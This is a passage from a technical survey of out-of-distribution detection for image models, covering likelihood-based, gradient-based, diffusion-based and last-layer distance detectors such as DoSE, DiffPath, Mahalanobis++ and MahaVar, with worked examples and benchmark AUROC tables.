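Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, studied which image features determine likelihood under Glow. They started with a simple feature, the difference between a pixel and the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and computed a rough likelihood for every image from the frequency of each difference. This likelihood ranked CIFAR-10 images and house numbers in nearly the same order as Glow did, with a rank correlation above 0.83. Likelihoods from small Glow models restricted to 8-by-8-pixel patches correlated even more strongly with those of the full model, at above 0.95.

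A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In another experiment, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated texture from content by combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixed image showed the objects from the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the amplitude image and below 0.05 with that of the phase image.

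Glow's structure offers a way to remove this influence. The version they used processes a 32-by-32 image at three scales. The first scale works on a 16-by-16 grid, outputs part of its results as z₁ and passes the rest on. The second does the same on an 8-by-8 grid and outputs z₂. The third works on a 4-by-4 grid and outputs everything that remains as z₃. If each split halves the values, the three parts hold 1,536, 768 and 768 numbers. The log-likelihood is then a sum of three contributions,

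log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x),

where each c_i contains the latent term for z_i and the volume term for the layers at that scale.

The values in z₁ leave the network early, when the convolutional layers have combined each pixel mainly with its neighbours. z₁ can therefore represent smooth patches and edges, which look much the same in all photographs, but hardly the shape of a whole object. Schirrmeister and colleagues confirmed the division by joining the z₃ of a CIFAR-10 image to the z₁ and z₂ of a house-number image and running the network in reverse. The resulting picture showed the CIFAR-10 object.

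The first two contributions also vary much more than the third, so they dominate the total. Glow models trained on different data sets ranked images almost identically by total likelihood, with an average correlation of 0.99. For c₃ alone, the correlation was 0.26, which means that the last scale depends far more on what each model learned from its own training data. These are the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 when a low contribution counts as unusual:

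| Unusual images | Full likelihood | 16 × 16 scale | 8 × 8 scale | 4 × 4 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.8% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 92.9% |
| Scenes | 69.3% | 70.3% | 56.5% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 50.7% | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The last-scale score has no weights to fit and needs no unusual examples. However, Schirrmeister and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 model from a Glow already trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, so its training data went beyond CIFAR-10. They also tried an outlier-calibrated version, which used Tiny Images as outliers during training, with an extra loss to lower their likelihood. This raised the last-scale AUROC to 96.4% for house numbers, 95.1% for scenes and 85.4% for CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 was by far the largest relative to chance, but Tiny Images contains many pictures of similar objects.

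### What the upper latent layers can reconstruct

*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to variational autoencoders with several layers of latent code. The lowest layer, z₁, is closest to the pixels, and the highest, z_L, holds the most general description of the image. The encoder infers all the layers from an image, while the generator works from the top layer down to the image. For each layer below the top, the generator has a conditional prior, which is a distribution over that layer's values given the layer above.

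A VAE trained on clothing reconstructs handwritten digits surprisingly well, because its lowest layer encodes strokes and edges that appear in both. To expose the difference between clothing and digits, Havtorn and colleagues discarded the encoder's values for the lowest k layers and drew replacements from the conditional prior. In a model trained on faces, the sunglasses on one face turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as more layers came from the prior, because most of the training faces had no glasses. Digits passed through the clothing model this way looked more and more like clothing.

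The score compares two estimates of the log-likelihood. Let 𝓛 be the usual lower bound that a VAE computes and 𝓛^(>k) the bound with the lowest k layers drawn from the prior. Then

LLR^(>k)(x) = 𝓛(x) − 𝓛^(>k)(x).

The difference between the two bounds is small if the upper layers predict the details of the image, and large if the model needs the encoder's low-level values to reproduce it. Each bound equals log p(x) minus a term that measures how far the chosen latent values are from the ideal ones. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels log p(x), the log-density that misleads other detectors. Like other likelihood ratios, the score does not depend on the format of the pixel values.

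Havtorn and colleagues report average bits per dimension, which show how much the choice of k matters. The last three columns give the increase over the full bound. The CIFAR-10 rows use BIVA, a more powerful VAE with ten latent layers.

| Trained on | Test images | Full bound | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 0.420 | +0.056 | +0.159 | |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.317 | +0.284 | +0.564 | |
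| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | +5.28 | +16.2 | +33.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.35 | +4.27 | +22.8 | +56.7 |

For the clothing model, replacing the lowest layer is enough to make digits stand out. For the CIFAR-10 model, replacing one layer affects house numbers less than typical images, so house numbers would still look more typical on average. They look less typical only at k = 2.

With k = 1, the AUROC for digits was 96.4%, compared with 26.8% for the full bound. A more accurate likelihood estimate raised the 96.4% to 98.4%. For house numbers, the AUROC with k = 2 was 81.1% for a VAE with four latent layers and 89.1% for BIVA. These figures are slightly optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the k that gave the highest AUROC on each unusual data set, although they describe the method as fully unsupervised.

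They suggest a rule for practical use that needs no unusual images. It computes a new image's score for every k, compares each score with its distribution over typical images, and uses the k at which the new image deviates most. Their main results don't test this rule. Checking many values of k also raises the false-alarm rate unless the threshold allows for it.

Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on the upper layers would probably fail if unusual images differed in low-level details, such as sensor noise, rather than in content. A score based on Glow's last scale has the same limitation.

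### Several statistics at once

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes DoSE, a detector that keeps all the terms, so its user need not choose in advance where to look for the difference. DoSE computes several statistics of each training image using a trained generator and estimates how often each value occurs. It flags a new image whose values are rare, whether too high or too low.

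For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, its latent term and its volume term. For a VAE there are five, including the quality of the reconstruction and the distance between the image's latent code and the prior. The simpler version of DoSE estimates a separate density for each statistic T_d and multiplies them:

q(x) = ∏_d (1 / (n h_d)) Σ_i φ((T_d(x) − T_d(x_i)) / h_d).

Here φ is a bell curve, x₁ to x_n are the training images, and h_d sets the width of the curve. Each training image adds a small bump at its value, so q is high where many training values are close together.

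Suppose that, for typical images, the latent term averages −10 and the volume term averages 7, each with a standard deviation of 1. An image with terms of −13 and 10 has the typical total of −3, so the typicality test accepts it. But each term is three standard deviations from its mean. If the two densities are Gaussian, their product at this point is about 1/8,100 of its peak, so DoSE flags the image.

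Similarly, a Glow model trained on faces gives CIFAR-10 images nearly the same total likelihood as faces. When Morningstar and colleagues plotted the latent term against the volume term, the two groups separated easily. The table gives AUROCs for single images. The last column uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data and so accounts for how the statistics vary together.

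| Glow trained on | Unusual images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, product | DoSE, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 40.4% | 63.4% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.4% | 87.0% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 91.4% | 84.8% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

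The product treats the three statistics as independent, but they cannot be, because Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. This may explain why the boundary did better on the first pair, although it did worse on house numbers. In the last row, where low likelihood was already a good indicator of unusual inputs, measuring rarity in both directions did not help.

DoSE needs no labels or unusual images, but it can only detect differences that show up in its statistics. It was barely better than chance on CIFAR-100 and equally poor at telling CIFAR-10 images from upside-down copies (53.3% for the product).

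### How strongly an image would change the weights

DoSE's volume term still depends on how the pixel values are recorded, which Le Lan and Dinh had identified as a basic weakness of likelihoods. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, avoid this dependence by using gradients, which determine how much a training step on an image would change the model's weights. After training, this change should be small for a typical image and larger for an unfamiliar one, much as an outlier shifts a fitted line more than a typical point does.

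Unlike activations, gradients describe the effect of changing the weights, and computing them requires an additional backward pass through the network. They still depend on the activations. If a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is δaᵀ, where δ describes how sensitive the log-likelihood is to the layer's outputs. The gradient's squared length is |δ|²|a|², so it reflects both that sensitivity and the size of the activations.

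#### The Fisher metric and the chi-square argument

Let g(x) be the gradient of log p(x) with respect to all P weights. Its plain length is a poor measure, because gradients in some layers are orders of magnitude larger than in others. If typical images have a squared gradient length of 1,000,000 in one layer and 1 in another, even a tenfold increase in the second hardly changes the total. The Fisher information metric corrects for this:

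‖g(x)‖²_F = g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x), where F is the average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ over images y that the model generates.

This metric has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance. The average gradient over a model's own samples is zero, so F is the covariance matrix of the gradients, and the metric measures how far g(x) lies from zero in units of their usual spread. If the gradients follow a Gaussian distribution, dividing by this spread leaves P independent values with a variance of 1, and the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution with P degrees of freedom. C. R. Rao derived this result in 1948 for models whose weights maximise the likelihood. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for a sum over many inputs but only an approximation for a single image.

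Dauncey and colleagues could not compute F for a whole network. Their Glow had about 44 million weights, so the matrix would have taken up 7,700 terabytes. They examined small parts of it and found that the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others on average. They therefore treated each layer separately and replaced its matrix with a single constant on the diagonal. The approximation is crude, since the off-diagonal entries are small but far more numerous. It reduces the measurement at layer j to the squared length of that layer's gradient,

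f_j(x) = ‖∇_j log p(x)‖².

If f_j is proportional to a chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom, its logarithm is close to Gaussian, and plots of the measured values agreed with this. The detector computes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of log f_j over typical images that the model did not train on. Treating the layers as independent, it multiplies their Gaussian densities into a joint density and flags images where this is low. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constants leaves

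S(x) = ½ Σ_j ((log f_j(x) − μ_j) / σ_j)².

A layer contributes to this sum if its gradient is unusually large or small. Subtracting μ_j removes each layer's unknown constant. The gradient lengths of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, but the correlation fades quickly with distance. Dauncey and colleagues also tried combining the layers with Fisher's rule, but the joint density did slightly better.

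#### Why the coordinates do not matter

Recording an image in different coordinates adds a term to its log density. The term depends on the image but not on the weights, so it disappears from the gradient with respect to the weights and f_j stays the same. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness, the likelihood changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. The average likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and house-number images had been 1.075 bits, so the conversion alone could change which images look unusual.

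The proof compares the same learned distribution in two image formats. Training an ordinary Glow model on converted images may produce a different distribution, in which case the gradients can also differ.

#### Where the gradients beat the typicality test

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five data sets and tested each model on the other four. For diffusion models they used the likelihood of only the final denoising step, because the full calculation took about a minute per image. The table shows AUROCs for single images, averaged over the four unusual sets.

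| Training data | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| Faces | 84.8% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 97.6% |
| Traffic signs | 61.1% | 94.8% | 50.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 72.1% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet | 53.7% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

The gradients did better on 17 of the 20 pairs with Glow, but on only ten with diffusion models, where they sometimes did much worse. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 90.1% with the typicality test and 55.7% with the gradients. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers to measure, 1,353 compared with 276 for the diffusion models.

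Both methods struggled when the training data were varied. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on CIFAR-10 should be expected to reject ImageNet pictures, since the two datasets do not clearly differ in subject. That does not explain the results on faces, which are not a CIFAR-10 class. Glow's gradients reached only 51.6% on single faces but 95.3% on batches of five, so each image carried some evidence, but too little to be reliable on its own.

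The method has no settings to tune and uses only held-out typical images. However, Dauncey and colleagues compared it with only one other detector on these models, the typicality test.

### The path from image to noise

A diffusion model generates an image in steps, predicting the remaining noise at each step and removing part of it. The process can also run in reverse, turning an image into noise along a fixed path. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) measures the shape of that path. Its detector, DiffPath, uses the network's outputs, the noise predictions at each step, rather than the activations of hidden layers.

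Let ε_t be the noise predicted at step t. Its length indicates how fast the image is changing at that point. The change in ε_t from one step to the next indicates how sharply the path bends. Predictions of (3, 4) and then (4, 3) both have length 5, for example, but the change between them has length 1.4. DiffPath summarises the whole path by one of two numbers:

R(x) = √(Σ_t ‖ε_t‖²) or C(x) = √(Σ_t ‖∂ε_t/∂t‖²).

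Like DoSE, it then estimates the density of this number over typical images and flags rare values. A six-number version includes statistics of both kinds. None of them requires examples of unusual images.

The diffusion model does not have to be trained on the typical data either. Heng and colleagues found that a model trained on ImageNet could turn images from other collections into nearly pure noise, so one model can work for many tasks. A developer who changes the definition of "typical" only has to estimate a new density. In Heng and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the likelihood under a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 9.1%. With the ImageNet model, R reached 85.6% and C reached 96.5%.

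The theory supports the method less well than these figures do. Heng and colleagues prove that the difference between two distributions depends on the differences between their noise predictions along the path. DiffPath's single-number statistics measure only lengths, and two predictions of the same length can point in opposite directions. In their own example of Gaussian data with mean a and unit variance, both statistics are proportional to the length of a. If typical data have a mean of 3 and unusual data a mean of −3, the two groups therefore get identical values even though they hardly overlap.

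Following the whole path also takes many runs of the network. *SCOPED* (2025) criticises DiffPath for this and instead takes a measurement at a well-chosen noise level. It compares the slope of the log density with its curvature, which can be computed from the diffusion model in one additional calculation. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared slope at x is |x|² and the total downward curvature is d. Their ratio is close to 1 for nearly all samples and 0 at the point of highest density, so it can be used to test whether a single input is typical.

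A sequence alternating between 1 and −1 also has a ratio of exactly 1, so the Gaussian version misses it, as the older distance test does. For non-Gaussian data, the ratio need not be 1, but *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it is still consistent across typical inputs and different for unusual ones.

### Features inside the denoiser

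Other diffusion detectors add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows why this reconstruction error can mislead even with a perfect model. The average error on unusual images minus the average error on typical ones is the sum of two parts. The first is a penalty for denoising unusual images with a model of typical ones, and it is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, which is negative if the unusual images are easier.

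For example, in one dimension, if typical values have mean 0 and variance 1 and the added noise also has variance 1, the best denoiser halves its input. Its average squared error is (v + 1)/4 for data with mean 0 and variance v. Typical data have an error of 0.50. Unusual data with a variance of 0.04 have an error of 0.26, so they look more typical, as data with little variation also do when scored by likelihood. Using a denoiser fitted to typical data raises their error by 0.22, but their lowest achievable error is 0.46 below that of typical data.

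DUO therefore adds a measurement from a hidden layer. It shifts the noisy image slightly in M random directions v₁ to v_M and records how the layer's activations φ respond:

r_j = (φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)) / (2δ).

The responses form a matrix whose largest eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer reacts along its most sensitive directions. The sensitivity score is the sum of these eigenvalues, averaged over noise levels. In the one-dimensional case, the score would not distinguish between inputs if measured at the output, because a denoiser that halves every input is equally sensitive to all of them. Real denoisers respond differently to different images, but Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can weaken or cancel differences that appear in a hidden layer.

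The final score combines the reconstruction error and the sensitivity after standardising both on typical images:

S(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x).

Only high values count as unusual. If an easy outlier has a reconstruction error two standard deviations below average and a sensitivity five above, weighting them equally gives a score of 1.5, because the low error cancels part of the evidence from the sensitivity. A two-sided method such as DoSE would count both deviations as unusual.

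To choose the layer, Javid and colleagues rotate typical images or turn them upside down, treat the results as unusual, and keep the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals. The altered copies are artificial outliers, so DUO is mildly outlier-calibrated, although Javid and colleagues call it fully unsupervised because it never uses images from another source. The procedure would help little with microscope slides or other images that have no natural orientation, since a rotated slide is just as typical as the original.

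Javid and colleagues report that DUO's average AUROC over 12 pairs of data sets is about six percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier detectors. They also report that DUO runs more than 30 times faster than EigenScore, the best of those detectors, which measures the uncertainty in the diffusion model's reconstruction. They claim the best results on near outliers and high-resolution images too. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and DUO is too recent to have had much independent testing.

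### Comparing the detectors

The nearest thing to a common test is CIFAR-10 against house numbers:

| Score | Generator | AUROC | Use of unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood at the last scale | Glow | 92.9% | None |
| Ratio of latent layers | BIVA | 89.1% | To choose k |
| DoSE, product | Glow | 97.3% | None |
| Layer-wise gradients | Glow | 87.5% | None |
| Layer-wise gradients | Diffusion | 55.7% | None |
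| Bending of the path, C | Diffusion | 96.5% | None |

These figures come from different papers and are hard to compare, because the same test can give very different results on two versions of the same model. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and faces as the unusual images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 84.8% for the typicality test on single images, while Dauncey and colleagues measured 36.8%. Dauncey and colleagues note that even how the images are resized can change the result. DoSE's 97.6% on faces and the gradients' 51.6% therefore do not show which score is better, since differences in the models and images may account for much of the gap.

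## 2021 to 2026: detectors that read only the last hidden layer

Most detectors built for classifiers since 2021 use only the last hidden layer, the logits computed from it, or both. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes the shift to the last hidden layer for the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues originally computed at several depths.

Detectors likely read only the last hidden layer partly because this takes less memory and computation. By 2021, researchers were testing detectors on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. A nearest-neighbour search over the raw outputs of ResNet-50's four stages would have to store 1.9 trillion activations, compared with 2.6 billion for the last hidden layer. Averaging each channel reduces the 1.9 trillion to 4.9 billion, but Lee and colleagues' perturbation still needs an extra pass through the network for every layer. A detector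 that reads a single layer also needs no fitted weights to combine scores from different layers.

The other reason for reading only the last layer is that it works well in large networks. Müller and Hein point out that the best classifiers are pre-trained on huge datasets, some of them private, so developers usually can't retrain these networks and have to add a detector afterwards. Distance-based detectors on the last layer of image transformers have done particularly well on ImageNet. However, Krumpl and colleagues report that single-layer detectors often do much worse on medical and industrial images.

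### Subtracting what all classes share

The Mahalanobis distance detects near outliers poorly. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the cause in a network trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as outliers. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the outliers were clearly farther from the class means than typical images. In the other directions, the two groups were about equally far from the means, but these directions still made up much of the total distance, and their random variation hid the difference.

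Relative Mahalanobis distance removes this shared part. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without class labels, and subtracts the squared distance d₀ to that Gaussian from the squared distance d_c to each class:

RMD(x) = min over c of (d_c(x) − d₀(x)).

Suppose a summary has two numbers, and the data has two equally common classes. The first number has a mean of −3 in one class and 3 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class. The second has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes. Over all the data, the first number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10.

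| Input | Nearest class | Class-blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), centre of a class | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 3), rare value in the shared direction | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 10), extreme value in the shared direction | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The relative distance can distinguish the second input from the third, while the plain distance cannot. But the relative distance gives the fourth input, which is far from all the training data, the same score as the centre of a class, because the subtraction removes all evidence in the shared direction.

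These are some of the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues report. The bacterial data are the genome sequences from the earlier likelihood-ratio work that inspired the method.

| Network | Typical / unusual | Plain | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Convolutional network for DNA | Known / new bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
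| Same transformer, then trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

The relative distance helped most where the plain distance performed poorly. Training the transformer further on CIFAR-100 helped much more, and after that training the relative distance did slightly worse than the plain one. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training removes most of the directions that do not separate the classes, which leaves little to subtract.

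Their finding also limits the scope of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result that directions with little variance held most of the evidence for detecting house numbers. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 much more than CIFAR-100 does, so the useful directions depend on the outliers.

### Neighbours and residuals

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), Sun and colleagues use distances to training examples instead of Gaussians. They divide the vector of last-hidden-layer values by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, so that every vector lies on a sphere of radius 1. The score is the distance from the input's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. This distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. Using the k-th neighbour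 instead of the first prevents a single stray training image from making an unusual input look typical.

Sun and colleagues' detector uses only the distance to an input's nearest neighbours, which the nearest-neighbour detectors of 2018 ignored. It doesn't need class labels, but it has to keep the training vectors. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes only milliseconds, even with billions of images. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the detector gives deviations equal weight in every direction, even directions in which the training data vary little.

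ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the last hidden layer with the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, argue that some outliers are easy to recognise from the layer and hard to recognise from the logits, while for others it is the reverse. The method finds the main subspace, which consists of the directions in which the training vectors vary most, and splits each input's vector into a part inside the subspace and a residual outside it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein set out the remaining steps in *In or Out?* (2023). ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to create a logit for an imaginary extra class:

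o₀ = α · |residual|, where α = (sum of the training images' highest logits) / (sum of their residual lengths).

It appends o₀ to the real logits as the logit of an extra class, applies the softmax, and uses the probability of that class as the score. The constant, which is computed from training data alone, makes the extra logit about as large on average as the highest real one.

Suppose training images have an average highest logit of 10 and an average residual length of 2, so α is 5. An input with logits of 10, 2 and 1 and a residual of 2 gets a score of 50%. With a residual of 2.4, the extra logit rises from 10 to 12 and the score rises to 88%. If the residual stays at 2 and the highest logit falls to 7, the score is 95%. Either a larger residual or a less confident classification can therefore cause the detector to flag an input.

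### Changing the activations before scoring

ReAct and ASH also work on the last hidden layer. They alter its activations, compute new logits from them, and apply an ordinary logit score instead of measuring how unusual the layer's vector is. One such score is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. In this form, a high energy score indicates a typical input.

ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, clips abnormally large activations because unusual images tend to produce extreme ones (summarised in Kim and Yoon's *MahaVar*, 2026). Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four activations. A typical image has activations of 2, 3, 2 and 2, giving a logit of 9. An unusual image has activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 8, and its higher logit of 9.5 makes it look more typical. If ReAct limits every activation to 3, the typical image's logit stays at 9 and the unusual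 image's falls to 4.5.

ReAct clips large activations, so an activation of 80 would have given the same result as 8. It discards how far the activation exceeds the threshold, which the Gram method would have used as its main evidence. The clipping only stops one extreme channel from making the classifier confident.

ASH sets activations below a threshold to zero and multiplies the others by a factor computed from the same input's activations. SCALE, a later method, only multiplies, and works about as well. Removing activations can lower the network's accuracy, but multiplying them all by the same positive factor hardly changes the ranking of the classes, because it scales every logit by that factor, apart from the constant terms. The scaling separates typical from unusual inputs only if typical ones tend to get a larger factor.

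How well these detectors work depends heavily on the network. In Kim and Yoon's tests on ImageNet, ASH and SCALE were the best detectors on ResNet-50, but ASH's AUROC was only 23% on each of two transformers, far worse than guessing. One likely reason is that a transformer's last-layer activations can be negative, unlike ResNet-50's. ASH removes the smallest values, so on a transformer it deletes strongly negative activations, which may carry as much information as large positive ones.

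### Why the length of the vector matters

The Mahalanobis distance also works better on some networks than on others, and a network's accuracy does not predict how well it works. Müller and Hein compared two transformers on NINCO, a near test set for ImageNet whose makers removed pictures of ImageNet's own classes. SwinV2-B had an accuracy of 87.1%, and its detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the unusual images. A ViT-B trained with a recipe called augreg had a lower accuracy, 84.5%, but its detector wrongly accepted only 31.3%.

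They traced the difference to the lengths of the last-layer vectors. If each class's vectors in SwinV2-B followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, as the method assumes, nearly all of them would have about the same length. The actual lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. In the augreg network, the lengths were roughly as expected from a Gaussian.

Unequal lengths distort the distance because classes with longer vectors tend to have a larger spread, but the method uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Suppose class A has a variance of 1 along some direction and class B has a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. An outlier 4 away from A's mean has a squared distance of 16 by A's own variance, but only 3.2 by the shared one. An ordinary image from B that lies 6 from B's mean has a squared distance of 4 by B's own variance, but 7.2 by the shared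 one, so the outlier now looks more typical than the ordinary image.

In SwinV2-B, inputs with short vectors got small distances whether they were typical or not. Müller and Hein found that lengthening the vectors of unusual images improved detection and shortening them made it worse. The detector also wrongly accepts plain black or single-colour images, because they activate the network so weakly that their vectors are short.

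Mahalanobis++ divides every vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance. To check the effect on the Gaussian fit, Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones. The deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network, where it was already low. They also ran 17 tests with simple artificial images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images as normal. With SwinV2-B, the detector failed ten tests before the change and none after it.

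They then compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks. The table shows FPR95, here the share of unusual images accepted, averaged over five test sets.

| Detector | All 44 networks | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B, augreg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% | 72.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 95.9% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 99.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
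| ASH | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.0% | 94.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 67.8% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 53.1% | 35.7% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 49.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 62.5% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |

Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain distance in 41 of the 44 networks, all except ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers, and was the best detector in 30. Normalising also helped the relative distance in 39 networks and lowered its average to 38.9%. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

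ASH did poorly here even on ResNet-50, where Kim and Yoon found it among the best detectors. The two papers used trained networks from different collections, so a result for "ResNet-50" may hold only for one set of weights.

### Neural collapse and the distances to every class

All these versions of the Mahalanobis distance keep only the nearest class. MahaVar, which Kim and Yoon published in May 2026, also uses the distances to the others. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues observed in classifiers trained long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. Four things happen together:

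- The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
- The weights that the network uses to compute each class's logit line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

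Training rarely reaches full collapse, but well-trained networks show a tendency towards it. A typical input is then close to one class mean and about equally far from all the rest, so its distances have a high variance. An unusual input often has no clear favourite, and its distances vary less. MahaVar adds this variance to the score, using vectors divided by their length:

S(x) = −min over c of d_c(x) + α · Var_c(d_c(x)).

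A higher score means a more typical input. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs, each with a squared distance of 4 to its nearest class. The first input has a squared distance of 14 to each of the other nine classes, so the variance of its ten squared distances is 9. The second has a squared distance of 8 to each of the other nine, so its variance is 1.44. With α at 0.1, their scores are −3.1 and −3.86, so the second input looks more unusual. Mahalanobis++ would give both inputs the same score.

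Kim and Yoon prove that an outlier has a lower variance than every typical input if the class means are perfectly spaced, typical vectors stay close enough to them, and the outlier's direction is far enough from that of every class mean. The last condition means that the proof does not cover an outlier that points towards a known class. Perfect spacing of C classes needs at least C − 1 dimensions, which is 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions and Swin-B has 1,024, but ViT-B has only 768. Adding the variance raised the AUROC by about 1.2 percentage points on both ResNet-50 and Swin-B but, as the theory would predict, by only 0.3 on ViT-B.

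The average AUROC over the three networks was 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for Mahalanobis++, 80.2% for the plain distance and 59.9% for the variance alone. Normalising therefore contributed much more than the variance.

MahaVar is outlier-calibrated, because Kim and Yoon chose α on validation sets that contain unusual images. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets. Raising α from its best value, 0.05, to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC on ResNet-50 from 92.8% to 89.3%. Kim and Yoon also tried a version that uses a ratio and needs no α. It did slightly better than the tuned version on ResNet-50 (88.4% against 88.2%), so the unusual examples may not be necessary.

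### Features that never registered the difference

Neural collapse also suggests a weakness of the last hidden layer. As training draws the images of a class together, it removes information that does not help tell the known classes apart, and a new kind of object may differ from them only in that information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects more generally that distance-based and logit-based detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different source. Distance-based detectors measure whether the input's vector is far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose.

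A small ResNet trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of test images correctly. But its vectors for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. The training had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Logits can fail in the same way. A network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

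For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated how much evidence is available in the last hidden layer. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both typical and unusual vectors, then tested it on new ones. The outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs taken from a larger version of ImageNet, with subjects that do not overlap with the usual 1,000 classes. Even with the largest network, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below 100%, a gap that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

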